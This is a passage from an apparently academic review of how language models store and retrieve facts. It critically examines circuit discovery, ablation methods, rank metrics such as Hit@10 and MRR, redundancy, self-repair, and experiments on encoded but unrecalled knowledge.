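Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to ambiguity about what counts as the task. In a toy model whose program they knew in advance, one edge carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input preserves the position information, so the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. They conclude that no circuit is the best one for a set of prompts until the experimenter has specified the ablation.

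For country languages, the type of ablation affects what a high Hit@10 means. Yao and colleagues used zero ablation, so their circuit has to include whatever makes the model name a language at all. If they had instead replaced activations with their averages over country prompts, that information would have survived outside the circuit, and even an empty circuit might have ranked common languages near the top. But zero ablation can push activations far outside their usual range, so the low score for fruit colours may partly reflect this disruption and not only a lack of knowledge in the circuit.

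### Sufficient circuits that are not necessary

*Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), which applies the method to facts that change over time, describes a knowledge circuit as a subgraph whose removal leaves the model unable to produce the right object. This definition implies that the circuit is necessary, but the search procedure ablates edges one after another and the main test runs the circuit alone, so neither shows what happens when the whole circuit is removed from the intact model.

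Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured sufficiency and necessity on the same circuits. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and designed it to be easy to analyze. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active at any position. For each of 16 prompts, they added neurons to a circuit in an order guided by their effect on the next word, up to a limit of 50, and calculated two ratios:

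F = probability with all other neurons zeroed / probability in the intact model

C = probability with the circuit's neurons zeroed / probability in the intact model

A sufficient circuit has F close to 1, and a necessary one has C close to 0. The table shows how many neurons five of the circuits needed to reach a threshold for F and for C.

| Next word | Neurons needed for F of at least 0.95 | Neurons needed for C of at most 0.2 |
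|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 11 |
| mirror | 3 | not reached with 50 |
| read | 10 | not reached with 50 |
| table | 19 | 4 |
| cry | 15 | 3 |

For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons alone reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror", yet zeroing them in the intact model left 91% of it. This is a clear example of a circuit that is sufficient but not necessary. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways that support the same word. They also state that a growing circuit generally becomes sufficient before it becomes necessary. By the two thresholds in the table, this is true of only 6 of the 16 prompts, so "mirror" is not typical of the set. On nine others, removing the circuit cut the probability to a fifth before the circuit could reproduce the prediction alone, and "eat" reached both thresholds at once.

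The small numbers also need some context. Korznikov and colleagues zeroed only MLP neurons, so every circuit ran with all the model's attention heads intact. They used the correct word to choose neurons for each prompt, then tested those neurons on the same prompt. The prompts call for a plausible continuation of a story, and the model is too small to have much knowledge of the world.

Hit@10 would have missed the necessity results for both "mirror" and "eat", because both words stay in the top ten when their circuits are removed. Without its three neurons, "mirror" still has a probability of about 0.90, so it must rank first. "Eat" falls from 0.98 to about 0.19, but it can't rank lower than fifth, because at most four other words can have a higher probability.

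Redundancy also appears in larger models and with real facts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for the layers that must process the name before the model can answer "German".

They first found the earliest layer after which the vector at the name needs no further processing, by copying the vector from one layer into all later ones and checking whether the answer stayed the same. They then searched for layers to skip, replacing the vector in those layers with one from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the remaining layers were enough. The search skipped as many layers as it could at each step until it had a short path.

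Most paths needed several layers but skipped others in between. For most facts, Hochman and colleagues also found at least one alternative path that was sufficient, usually longer and deeper in the model. Their standard is stricter than Hit@10, because the right answer has to come first. This result is a serious problem for the view that a sufficient circuit is where the model keeps a fact. If two different sets of layers can each produce "German", finding one does not show that the knowledge is only there.

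Ablating a circuit on new questions can show how far it is needed beyond the facts used to find it. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), researchers found a circuit for answers from memory on 800 questions and ablated it on 200 others. They concluded that many of these questions rely on similar circuits, though with somewhat more exceptions than when the answer is in the prompt. This is evidence that recall uses shared machinery, which is a weaker claim than that the circuit contains the answers to the 200 questions.

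### Circuits while a model learns new facts

If a circuit holds knowledge, its Hit@10 should rise as the model learns. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* by training several small models further on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. Some of the new facts were about people the model already had some knowledge of, and others were about people new to it. At successive points in training, the researchers used one set of facts to find a circuit and measured its Hit@10 on a second set. The second set was in the training data but was not used to find the circuit.

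Hit@10 rose during training, then levelled off. It was consistently higher for new facts about known people than for facts about new people, and higher for facts that appeared often in the training text. The score covers only the first token of each answer, so part of the rise may come from learning how the names of cities or universities usually begin. That should help with known and new people alike, so it doesn't readily explain the gap between them.

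The whole models showed the same gap. Ou and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture how the model learns in general. But they sized each circuit to keep over 70% of its model's performance, so the circuit will tend to improve whenever the model does. The circuits were also much larger than the earlier ones. For GPT-2 Medium they kept 20,000 edges, compared with at most 573 in Yao and colleagues' table, although the two papers may count edges differently. The finding about known and unknown people is useful evidence about learning, but Ou and colleagues could have obtained it without circuits.

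In another experiment, on GPT-2 Small, Ou and colleagues took the list of edges chosen at one point in training and applied it to the model's weights from every other point. Lists from after an early turning point, when the structure of the circuits began to stabilize, ended up performing 54% better on average than lists from before it, so this result does depend on the choice of edges. But even the edges chosen at the earliest point, when the model can have learned little about the invented people, put more of the right answers in the top ten when applied to later weights. Only the weights had changed, so the new facts must have entered through them. A circuit in this sense is closer to a route that many facts can use, including facts the model learned after the researchers chose the edges.

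## The view that rank measures retrieval and not storage

On the third view, ranks mostly measure how well a model retrieves an answer for one particular prompt. A retrieval route shared by many facts may fail for a fact that the weights contain. Supporters of this view can also point to models that have not been ablated, which can encode a fact and still rank the answer low, or rank an answer high without encoding the fact.

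Researchers usually test whether a model encodes a fact it fails to recall by giving it some help and checking whether it then produces the answer. The result is weaker evidence if the help could have supplied the answer.

### Answers a model recognizes but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave models the greatest possible help, which is the answer itself. They listed correct and incorrect answers to a question, scored each one, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They define knowledge of the fact as

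K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The value of K depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of outputting "True" when prompted to judge the answer. Their internal score comes from a probe, a small linear classifier that estimates how likely a candidate answer is to be correct. Its input is a vector from inside the model after the model has processed the question and the answer. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer.

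In one example, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
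| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model answers "BMW" about three times out of four, but the probe puts both correct answers ahead of all four wrong ones.

K is itself a rank score. With one correct answer at rank r among N candidates, it equals (N − r)/(N − 1). If every question has the same number of candidates, the adjusted mean rank index is 2K − 1, with K averaged over the questions. So Gekhman and colleagues' results count against ranking by output probability, not against ranking in general.

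The experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the correct answer was added if it was missing. The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and every relation. It beat the best external score by 40% on average, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because its "True" probabilities were fairly accurate, so it could often verify answers it was unlikely to generate.

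In 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave that answer a probability below 0.01. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as perfect knowledge that the model practically never expresses. The result is less surprising if the lists are short. The 7.2% is about 13% of the questions without a correct sample, and a random score would rank the added correct answer first that often with about seven wrong answers on the list; the Volvo list has four. The overall advantage of 40% is safer evidence because the probe and the external scores ranked the same lists.

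A probe can also detect information that the model never uses when it generates text. The experiment therefore shows that the model represents the right answer differently from wrong ones once it has the answer, but not that it could find the answer unaided.

### Encoded facts and recallable facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated encoding from recall using only the models' responses, so they could test commercial systems as well. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the source text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question placed at the end. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets more than half of its gradable responses right in at least one task. Models probably saw the same passages in training, so this context is the prompt most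 likely to elicit the fact.

A fact counts as known only if the model passes a much harder test without the passage. It must answer four questions, and more than half of its responses to each must again be correct. Two of the questions are direct, such as "Where did the band Oasis play their first gig?", and two are reversed, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could generate intermediate reasoning before answering, they still failed to recall 11–12%. Results for Google's Gemma 3 family suggest that size mainly helps with encoding. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures became more common.

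Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model passed each test independently with probability 0.9, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%. Results on questions about the same fact are surely correlated, which makes the real distortion smaller, but the gap is hard to interpret without correcting for that distortion.

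The finding about rare facts has the same problem. For Gemini-3-Pro, the encoding rate was 99.5% for facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% for facts from the least visited fifth. Among encoded facts, direct recall was 84.6% for the most visited fifth and 63.3% for the least visited. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with rare facts now lies mostly in recalling them. But if the tests were independent, pass rates on each test of 96% for common facts and 89% for rare ones would produce that gap in recall and almost no gap in encoding, so rare facts might just be somewhat harder on every test.

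The comparison between directions is fairer because the same rule applies to direct and reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. In a multiple-choice version with four options, the reversed questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the rest. A model that had learned the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk in only one direction should have done worse on the reversed questions in both formats. Choosing from four options is much easier than ranking the whole vocabulary. An answer ranked 40th in the vocabulary can still rank first among four options, so a model can rank an answer low on an open question and still recognize it reliably.

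When models trained to reason before answering did so, they recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions needed more than one step, so Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps the model find a stored answer rather than work one out.

They graded generated answers and did not compute ranks, so the correct answer could have ranked second in a case they counted as a recall failure. Their results show that whether the correct answer ranks first is a poor test of what a model encodes, but not how many of the missed answers also ranked outside the top ten.

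### Making lost answers recallable

Another way to show that a model already had a fact is to improve its recall without teaching it the fact. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning. They had a model generate several short answers to each training question, then adjusted the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. They removed every test question about a fact that also occurred in the training questions, and told the models to answer without reasoning first.

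On three of four question sets, accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to the original model. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The training could not have supplied the test answers, so the models must already have had some knowledge that helped them answer.

Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers per test question from the original model and counted how often the correct one appeared. They then looked at questions that the original model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token.

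| Correct answers among 128 samples | Share of these questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Yang and colleagues also measured how many samples each model needed to produce a correct answer. One or two samples after training often did as well as 16 or 32 before it. With 256 samples, the difference between the models almost disappeared. They conclude that training moved correct answers up from the low-probability tail. Liu and colleagues gave a similar explanation in *PretrainRL* for the gap between hit ratio and accuracy.

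The conclusion fits answers that the original model produced fairly often. It is less certain for answers the model rarely produced, because a correct answer among 256 samples may be a lucky guess, especially when a question has few plausible answers. Training may also have made the models better at guessing, for example by teaching them what sort of answer a dataset favours. The gains carried over from one dataset to another, which makes habits specific to one dataset a less likely explanation, but better guessing in general could still explain them.

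Zero correct answers in 128 samples doesn't imply a poor rank, either. An answer with a probability of 2% will be missing from about 8% of such sets of samples. It could rank second if a single wrong answer takes most of the remaining probability, and in any case it can't rank lower than 49th. Yang and colleagues recovered answers with low probabilities, some of which may have had high ranks all along.

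SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, was the exception. The original models answered only 4–5% of them correctly, and training made no meaningful difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that correct answers came up too rarely for the training to reinforce them. The models may also lack many of these facts, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) first damaged recall and then tried to restore it. They trained copies of three models on questions and answers, varying the share of facts that the original model did not know. The more unknown facts a copy learned, the worse it did on test questions about other facts. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that grew steadily stronger or weaker as this share increased. Finally, they added or subtracted a multiple of one feature's direction in the middle layer's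 residual stream and tested the damaged copy again.

| Model | Accuracy, trained on known facts | Accuracy, trained on unknown facts | After steering one feature | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.238 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.360 | 0.191 | 0.227 | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.319 | 0.157 | 0.219 | 38% |

A single direction in the residual stream can't hold the answers to many different questions, so if adding it restores the correct answers, they must still be stored in the weights. Depending on the feature, the copy trained on known facts could also recall 72–87% of the recovered facts. Features that had not changed with the share of unknown facts mostly lowered accuracy.

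Some of the recovery could still come from guessing. Many of the recovered answers are countries or capitals, and for one Llama feature more than half concern a single relation, country of origin. Steering that feature, which responds to locations, cities and countries, might change which countries the model favours, and common countries are often correct. A model trained on known facts would tend to get the same easy questions right, so the overlap of 72–87% does not rule out guessing. Dimakopoulos and colleagues say only that part of the forgetting seems to reflect disrupted access, and that they have not established how it happens.

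### Facts tied to a form of words

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) largely avoid the problem of guessing by inventing countries and capitals. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small model, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the other saw them in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new facts from identical statements. Any later difference in recalling the new facts must come from the first stage, when neither copy had seen them.

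| Prompt for a new fact | Trained first on statements only | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

Each figure is the share of capitals that the model generated exactly. A researcher who tested the statement-only copy with just the third prompt would conclude that it had learned nothing. Its score on that prompt stayed at zero even when it was trained four times as long on the new facts.

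Jang and colleagues also ranked each correct capital against only the 2,000 invented capitals. By this measure too, the statement-only copy eventually did far worse on the third prompt than on the statement. The model's starting with some other kind of word, as a chat model might, therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, and restricting the candidates to answers of the right type doesn't make up for a badly matched prompt.

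They then replaced the vector just before the answer on the failing prompt, in the statement-only copy of the model, with the corresponding vector from the statement prompt. Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. A vector from a statement about a different country worked almost as well (0.951), and so did one from a statement about a currency (0.946). These vectors can't have supplied the capital, because they came from prompts about other facts. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement prompt from 0.997 to 0.023, even though the model's weights were unchanged.

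Of the experiments on hidden knowledge, this one gives the clearest evidence that a model can fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. Its scope is narrower, though, because the facts are artificial, the models are small, and the effect depends on what a model has already learned about a given kind of prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 0.603 on the third prompt without any intervention. A large model trained on many kinds of text will probably have fewer retrieval failures of this sort, although the results on reversed questions suggest that some remain.

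### High ranks from guessing

A model can also rank the right answer high when it doesn't encode the fact. Suppose the prompts in a test are about which sport each athlete plays, and there are only eight possible answers. A model that has learned nothing about the athletes can still learn that the answer is always a sport. If it ranks the eight sports above every other token, every right answer is in the top ten and Hit@10 is 1.00.

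MRR is lower but still looks respectable. If the eight sports come in random order, the formula for chance MRR gives 0.34. The model can do better by putting common sports first. Suppose 40% of the athletes play the most common sport, 20% the next, 10% each of the next two and 5% each of the last four. Ranking the sports in that order for every athlete gives

0.40/1 + 0.20/2 + 0.10/3 + 0.10/4 + 0.05/5 + 0.05/6 + 0.05/7 + 0.05/8 = 0.59

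| What the model does | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls every athlete's sport | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ranks the sports by how common they are | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Ranks the sports at random | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Ranks the sports by how common they are, after "the", "a" and "his" | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Hit@10 is nearly the same for a model that recalls every fact as for three models that recall none, which may explain the perfect scores for occupation and age in Yao and colleagues' table. An ablation that turned the model in the first row into the one in the second would remove everything the model could recall about individual athletes without changing Hit@10. The chance adjustment makes almost no difference on a full vocabulary, so a fairer baseline is the score of a fixed list of the relation's most common answers.

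Although MRR falls in this example, it is higher for the model that guesses by frequency (0.59) than for one that recalls every fact but always puts "the" ahead of the answer (0.50).

Guesses can also depend on the subject, which makes them harder to detect. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. To collect clear examples, they prompted models about people, towns and companies that do not exist. GPT-2 XL's top three predictions for citizenship included "Ukraine" for "Serok Nuvrome" in six different wordings and "Canada" for "Balo Windhair" in five. If these people were real citizens of those countries, Hit@10 would count all these predictions as recall.

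Saynova and colleagues sort a model's predictions into four groups with three tests:

1. A prediction that isn't an answer of the right type, such as "the", is generic language modelling.
2. An answer of the right type that is in the top three for only one wording is guesswork.
3. An answer that is in the top three for at least five wordings is either recall or a heuristic, meaning a shortcut based on the surface of the prompt. To count as recall, it has to be correct, concern a subject popular enough for the model to have memorized it, and have no sign of a shortcut.

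They look for shortcuts in three ways. They check whether the answer appears in the subject's name. They replace the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and check whether the answer still ranks in the top ten. For people, they also use prompts such as "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" and check whether the answer ranks in the top ten.

They applied these ideas to 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, taken from the widely used test set CounterFact. They judged that the model probably relied on a shortcut for 510 of these facts, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorized. Both counts are estimates, because a shortcut that leads to the right answer may not be the one the model used, and Wikipedia page views are only a rough guide to what it memorized. But the counts are large enough to matter for any study that treats a correct prediction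 as a recalled fact.

The groups also behave differently inside the model. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's representation and then restores the original activations one place at a time to see where this recovers the prediction. For recalled facts, the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token mattered most. Guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and no single position stood out for the shortcuts. A mixture with about a third of each still produced the pattern for recalled facts. An experimenter who finds that a component is important on a mixed test set could therefore wrongly conclude that it is important for all the prompts.

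### What the top ten catches

Defenders of Hit@10 can reply that it detects partial success that accuracy misses. If a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, at most eight other answers can be more likely, so the correct answer must be in the top ten when whole answers are ranked. Accuracy counts such a question as a failure, but in Yang and colleagues' study, about half of the failed questions at roughly this level were answered correctly after training. Hit@10 would have identified many of them as promising before training.

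In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked partial success during the training of OLMo-7B. They tested 40 of its published intermediate checkpoints and the final model. Seven of their ten relations mostly have places as answers, such as a country's capital or a landmark's city. The other three have people as answers: a book's author, a film's director and a company's chief executive. At each checkpoint, they recorded how often the answer's first token ranked first and how often it ranked in the top ten.

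The model ranked 80% of the place names first after about 104 billion tokens of training text, but needed about 293 billion to do the same for people's names. The right names entered the top ten well before they reached first place. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model had the right name among its candidates fairly early and still had to learn to rank it above the others. They suggest that people were harder because the training text contains many more prominent names of people than of places.

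The informative result is the delay between an answer entering the top ten and reaching first place. The order was certain, because a first-place answer is also in the top ten. Someone who looked only at first place would have missed the model's progress on names during that delay.

It is less clear whether this progress reflected knowledge of the films and books, because the score covers only the first token. A model that has learned only that directors are often called Robert, David or Steven could fill its top ten with common first names. It would score a hit for *Forrest Gump*, which Robert Zemeckis directed, without having learned anything about the film. The three relations have only 47 facts in total, so a few such names would visibly change the score.

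Running the same prompts with invented titles would help separate the two explanations. If "Robert" is in the top ten for films that don't exist, the hit for *Forrest Gump* is little evidence that the model has learned who directed it. If the name appears only for films directed by someone called Robert, the model has learned something about those films, even when it ranks the name eighth.

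## Does ablation remove the fact or disturb its retrieval?

Switching off a component removes what its weights contributed and also changes the input to every later layer. If the correct answer, "French", then drops from first place to fiftieth, either change could be the cause.

The three views predict different results from follow-up tests. If ablation removes the stored fact, the answer should stay lost when the experimenter rewords the question, while facts stored elsewhere should survive. If it disrupts retrieval, the weights still contain the fact. Another wording, or a steering vector like those of Dimakopoulos and colleagues, may bring the answer back while the component is still off, and other facts that use the same route should also be harder to recall. The circuit view predicts that ranks stay about the same when the experimenter keeps the circuit and worsen when they break it.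 Since a circuit can include both the stored fact and the route to it, neither result shows which of them the ablation affected.

These predictions could have exceptions. A model that stores a fact in two places will still recall it after ablation removes one copy. If a fact has only one retrieval route and ablation removes it, the model will remain unable to recall the fact even though the weights still contain it.

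### Unchanged ranks and self-repair

A component's direct effect on the target is the amount its output vector adds to the target's logit. Its total effect is how much ablating the component changes that logit when later layers can respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because ablation also removes input that later layers may need.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared a layer's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it, using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used factual prompts from CounterFact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured both effects on the logit of the model's top token. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger, so later parts of the model were making up for the loss.

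In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some later MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. The compensation was only partial, and they describe such detailed examples as largely anecdotal. But a partial repair may be enough to keep the answer in first place, and an experimenter who looked only at Hit@10 or MRR could then wrongly conclude that layer 18 plays no part in recall.

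It's unclear whether layer 20 only pushes up the answer's logit or also replaces information that layer 18 supplied to the rest of the model. McGrath and colleagues note that they would need to ablate several layers together to find out.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads instead of whole layers and defined the effect as

self-repair = change in the target's logit − change in the head's direct effect

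If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers measured this by ablating each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training text, and repeated the test on other models. Later components partly made up for the loss of many late heads, and sometimes overcorrected, leaving the right token's logit higher than before. The amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction for self-repair will work. The text was general, so the amounts may differ for factual prompts.

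Part of this repair leaves the answer's rank unchanged. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final normalization, which divides by a smaller number once a head's output is gone. This scales up all the logits by the same factor, so "French" doesn't regain any lost places. Its rank can recover only if later heads or MLP layers change their output.

Cutting only the direct path prevents self-repair. The experimenter subtracts the component's vector from the final stream but leaves the input to all later layers unchanged, so those layers have nothing to respond to. But this also hides everything the component does through later layers. Yu and Ananiadou's query neurons, which mostly work by activating other neurons, would appear to do very little.

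### Several contributors to one answer

An answer can also keep its rank after an ablation without any repair, if the remaining components were already enough to keep it there. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured direct effects with direct logit attribution, which multiplies each component's output by the output matrix without ablating anything. They extended the method to split each head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject and the part that comes from the relation. Most of their tests used Pythia-2.8B and facts whose answers were already in its top ten.

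For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read the subject and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read the relation and promote countries in general.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers promote many possible answers to the relation.

"Italy" ranks first because all the components promote it, even where no single component ranks it first. The subject heads are not very selective. One of them still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

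If recall works by adding the contributions of several components, there may be no single component that stores the fact. Removing a subject head could let other countries overtake "Italy", while removing a relation head could let "Rome" overtake it. Either ablation might leave the rank of "Italy" unchanged if its lead is large enough.

Two papers on "degenerate knowledge neurons" give a stronger account of such redundancy. According to *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), two distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact, and the model needs at least one of them to be active. Each set may also store other facts, so the sets aren't simply spare copies. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea from pairs of neurons to larger groups that can each express the fact independently. On this account, when two sets store a fact, the model loses the answer only if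 both are ablated.

The same pattern can arise without duplicate storage. In the earlier example with two heads, removing either one left "French" ranked first, and removing both dropped it to second. Judged by rank, either head is sufficient while the rest of the model is intact, but neither has to contain the fact. A joint ablation therefore shows that two sets of components can substitute for each other, but not that each one stores the fact.

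An unchanged Hit@10 after ablation is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Before drawing that conclusion, an experimenter would at least have to check the target's lead over its competitors and ablate the component together with the others that promote the same answer.

### One early head and a near-total collapse

If ablating a component makes recall collapse, that does not show that the component stores facts. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, wrote 493 factual prompts with one-token answers and ablated attention heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ablation in the first layer (layer 0) cut accuracy by 97.2%, to 1.7% from an implied starting value of about 61%. Pythia-1.4B took 50 ablations to lose 80% of its accuracy on facts that all the Pythia models could recall, and 36 to lose the same share on all the facts that it could recall.

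It is unclear how much of layer 0 the experiment ablated. The text gives the 97.2% figure for ablating a single key-value head, but the caption of the results table gives it for ablating all the layer's attention heads.

A key-value head is also a larger unit than an ordinary attention head. An attention head compares its query with each token's key to set how much of that token's value it uses. In Pythia, each head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set. Each layer of the 1.5B model has two key-value heads, each serving six query heads, so ablating one disables half the layer's attention. This explains only part of the contrast with Pythia, since 50 heads are 13% of Pythia-1.4B's 384 and six query heads are under 2% of Qwen's 336.

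Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates recall in a single bottleneck. But the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as he acknowledges, so grouped-query attention may not be the cause.

The top-scoring head for facts is in layer 0, and it looks much more like a source of input for the rest of the model than a store of facts. Layer 0 receives little more than the vectors of the individual tokens. At each position it adds a mixture of information about those tokens, and all 27 later layers work from the result. The same head also scores highest on a task that requires no stored facts. Given "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the model has to answer "Mary", a name that is already in the prompt. Ablating the head turned a lead of 1.37 for the right name into a deficit of 1.03. Since the model needs this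 head for copying names as well as for recalling capitals, the head's importance can't come from storing capitals.

Venkatesh reports that ablating other layers did not reduce factual accuracy. This shows that not every ablation ruins the model, but it doesn't show whether the effect is specific to this head or common to layer 0. Testing that would require ablating the other key-value head in the same layer and reporting the result separately. Measuring the damage on ordinary text would also help, because if the ablated model can no longer continue a simple sentence, its failure on capitals isn't evidence of a problem specific to facts.

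### Better predictions after ablation

Ablation can also improve factual predictions. In the test already mentioned, Balogh used Dai and colleagues' method to score neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, then zeroed the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 prompts. The right answer's probability rose for 17 of the prompts, by up to 24 percentage points, and fell clearly for only one.

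The neurons were largely the same from prompt to prompt. Eight appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists, which would be strange if they stored separate facts about Paris, Jupiter and gold. Many push the output towards words such as "the" and "in". Balogh therefore argues that the neurons direct the prediction towards or away from common words, and that the factual answer comes from earlier layers.

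The improvement is hard to reconcile with the selection method, which favours neurons whose removal lowers the right answer's probability. Balogh may have ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores, or removing 20 together may have a different effect from removing each alone. Until the cause is clear, the result is weak evidence about the neurons Dai and colleagues selected in BERT.

Another test by Balogh does use ranks. He built up the last MLP layer's contribution on 160 factual prompts, adding neurons in an order that did not depend on the answer, and checked whether that contribution alone favoured the right token. It put the answer in the top ten for 18 prompts, a Hit@10 of 0.11, and the median rank was around 1,900. The successes were mostly phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". The whole model ranked "Paris" fifth on its prompt,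 but the layer's contribution alone ranked it 6,092nd. So this layer does not supply most of the answers by itself. Earlier MLP layers might, and Balogh cites Geva and colleagues, who found that middle layers promote correct answers.

Balogh did not report ranks for the zeroing experiment. If removing the neurons mainly weakens "the" and "in", MRR over the whole vocabulary would probably rise, but "French" might keep the same rank among languages. MRR would then rise because those common words compete less, not because the model recalls the fact better. Zeroing 20 neurons from the group that Balogh believes controls this process also made GPT-2 Small slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 2.1%.

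### What replaces the missing output

Whether an ablation disturbs the rest of the model depends partly on the value that replaces the component's output. Many components never output anything close to zero, so zero is a less neutral choice than it seems.

Suppose a head supplies between 4 and 6 to the input of a later neuron on every prompt, and the neuron subtracts 4 and passes on the rest. In the intact model, the neuron's activation is between 0 and 2, and it is 2 on the France prompt. Mean ablation sets the head's contribution to 5, so the activation is always 1. The neuron no longer distinguishes France from other countries but otherwise works normally. Zero ablation changes the neuron's input to −4, a value it never had in training, and the neuron stays inactive on every prompt. If other components depend on its usual output, they malfunction too. Recall then collapses because the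 model is in a state that training did not prepare it for, regardless of the head's role in recalling the fact about France.

Mean ablation has a weaker form of the same problem. If a head outputs 0 on half of the prompts and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, which no prompt produces. Resample ablation always uses a value that the head outputs on some prompt, although that value may not fit the rest of the current prompt. The result also depends on which replacement prompt is used. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation and found substantial differences between them.

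Rushing and Nanda compared resampling, mean ablation and zeroing on one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The final scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. For another head in that layer, zeroing sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. No later head or MLP layer could have compensated, so the rise came from the rescaling alone. The effect of zeroing was not always this extreme.

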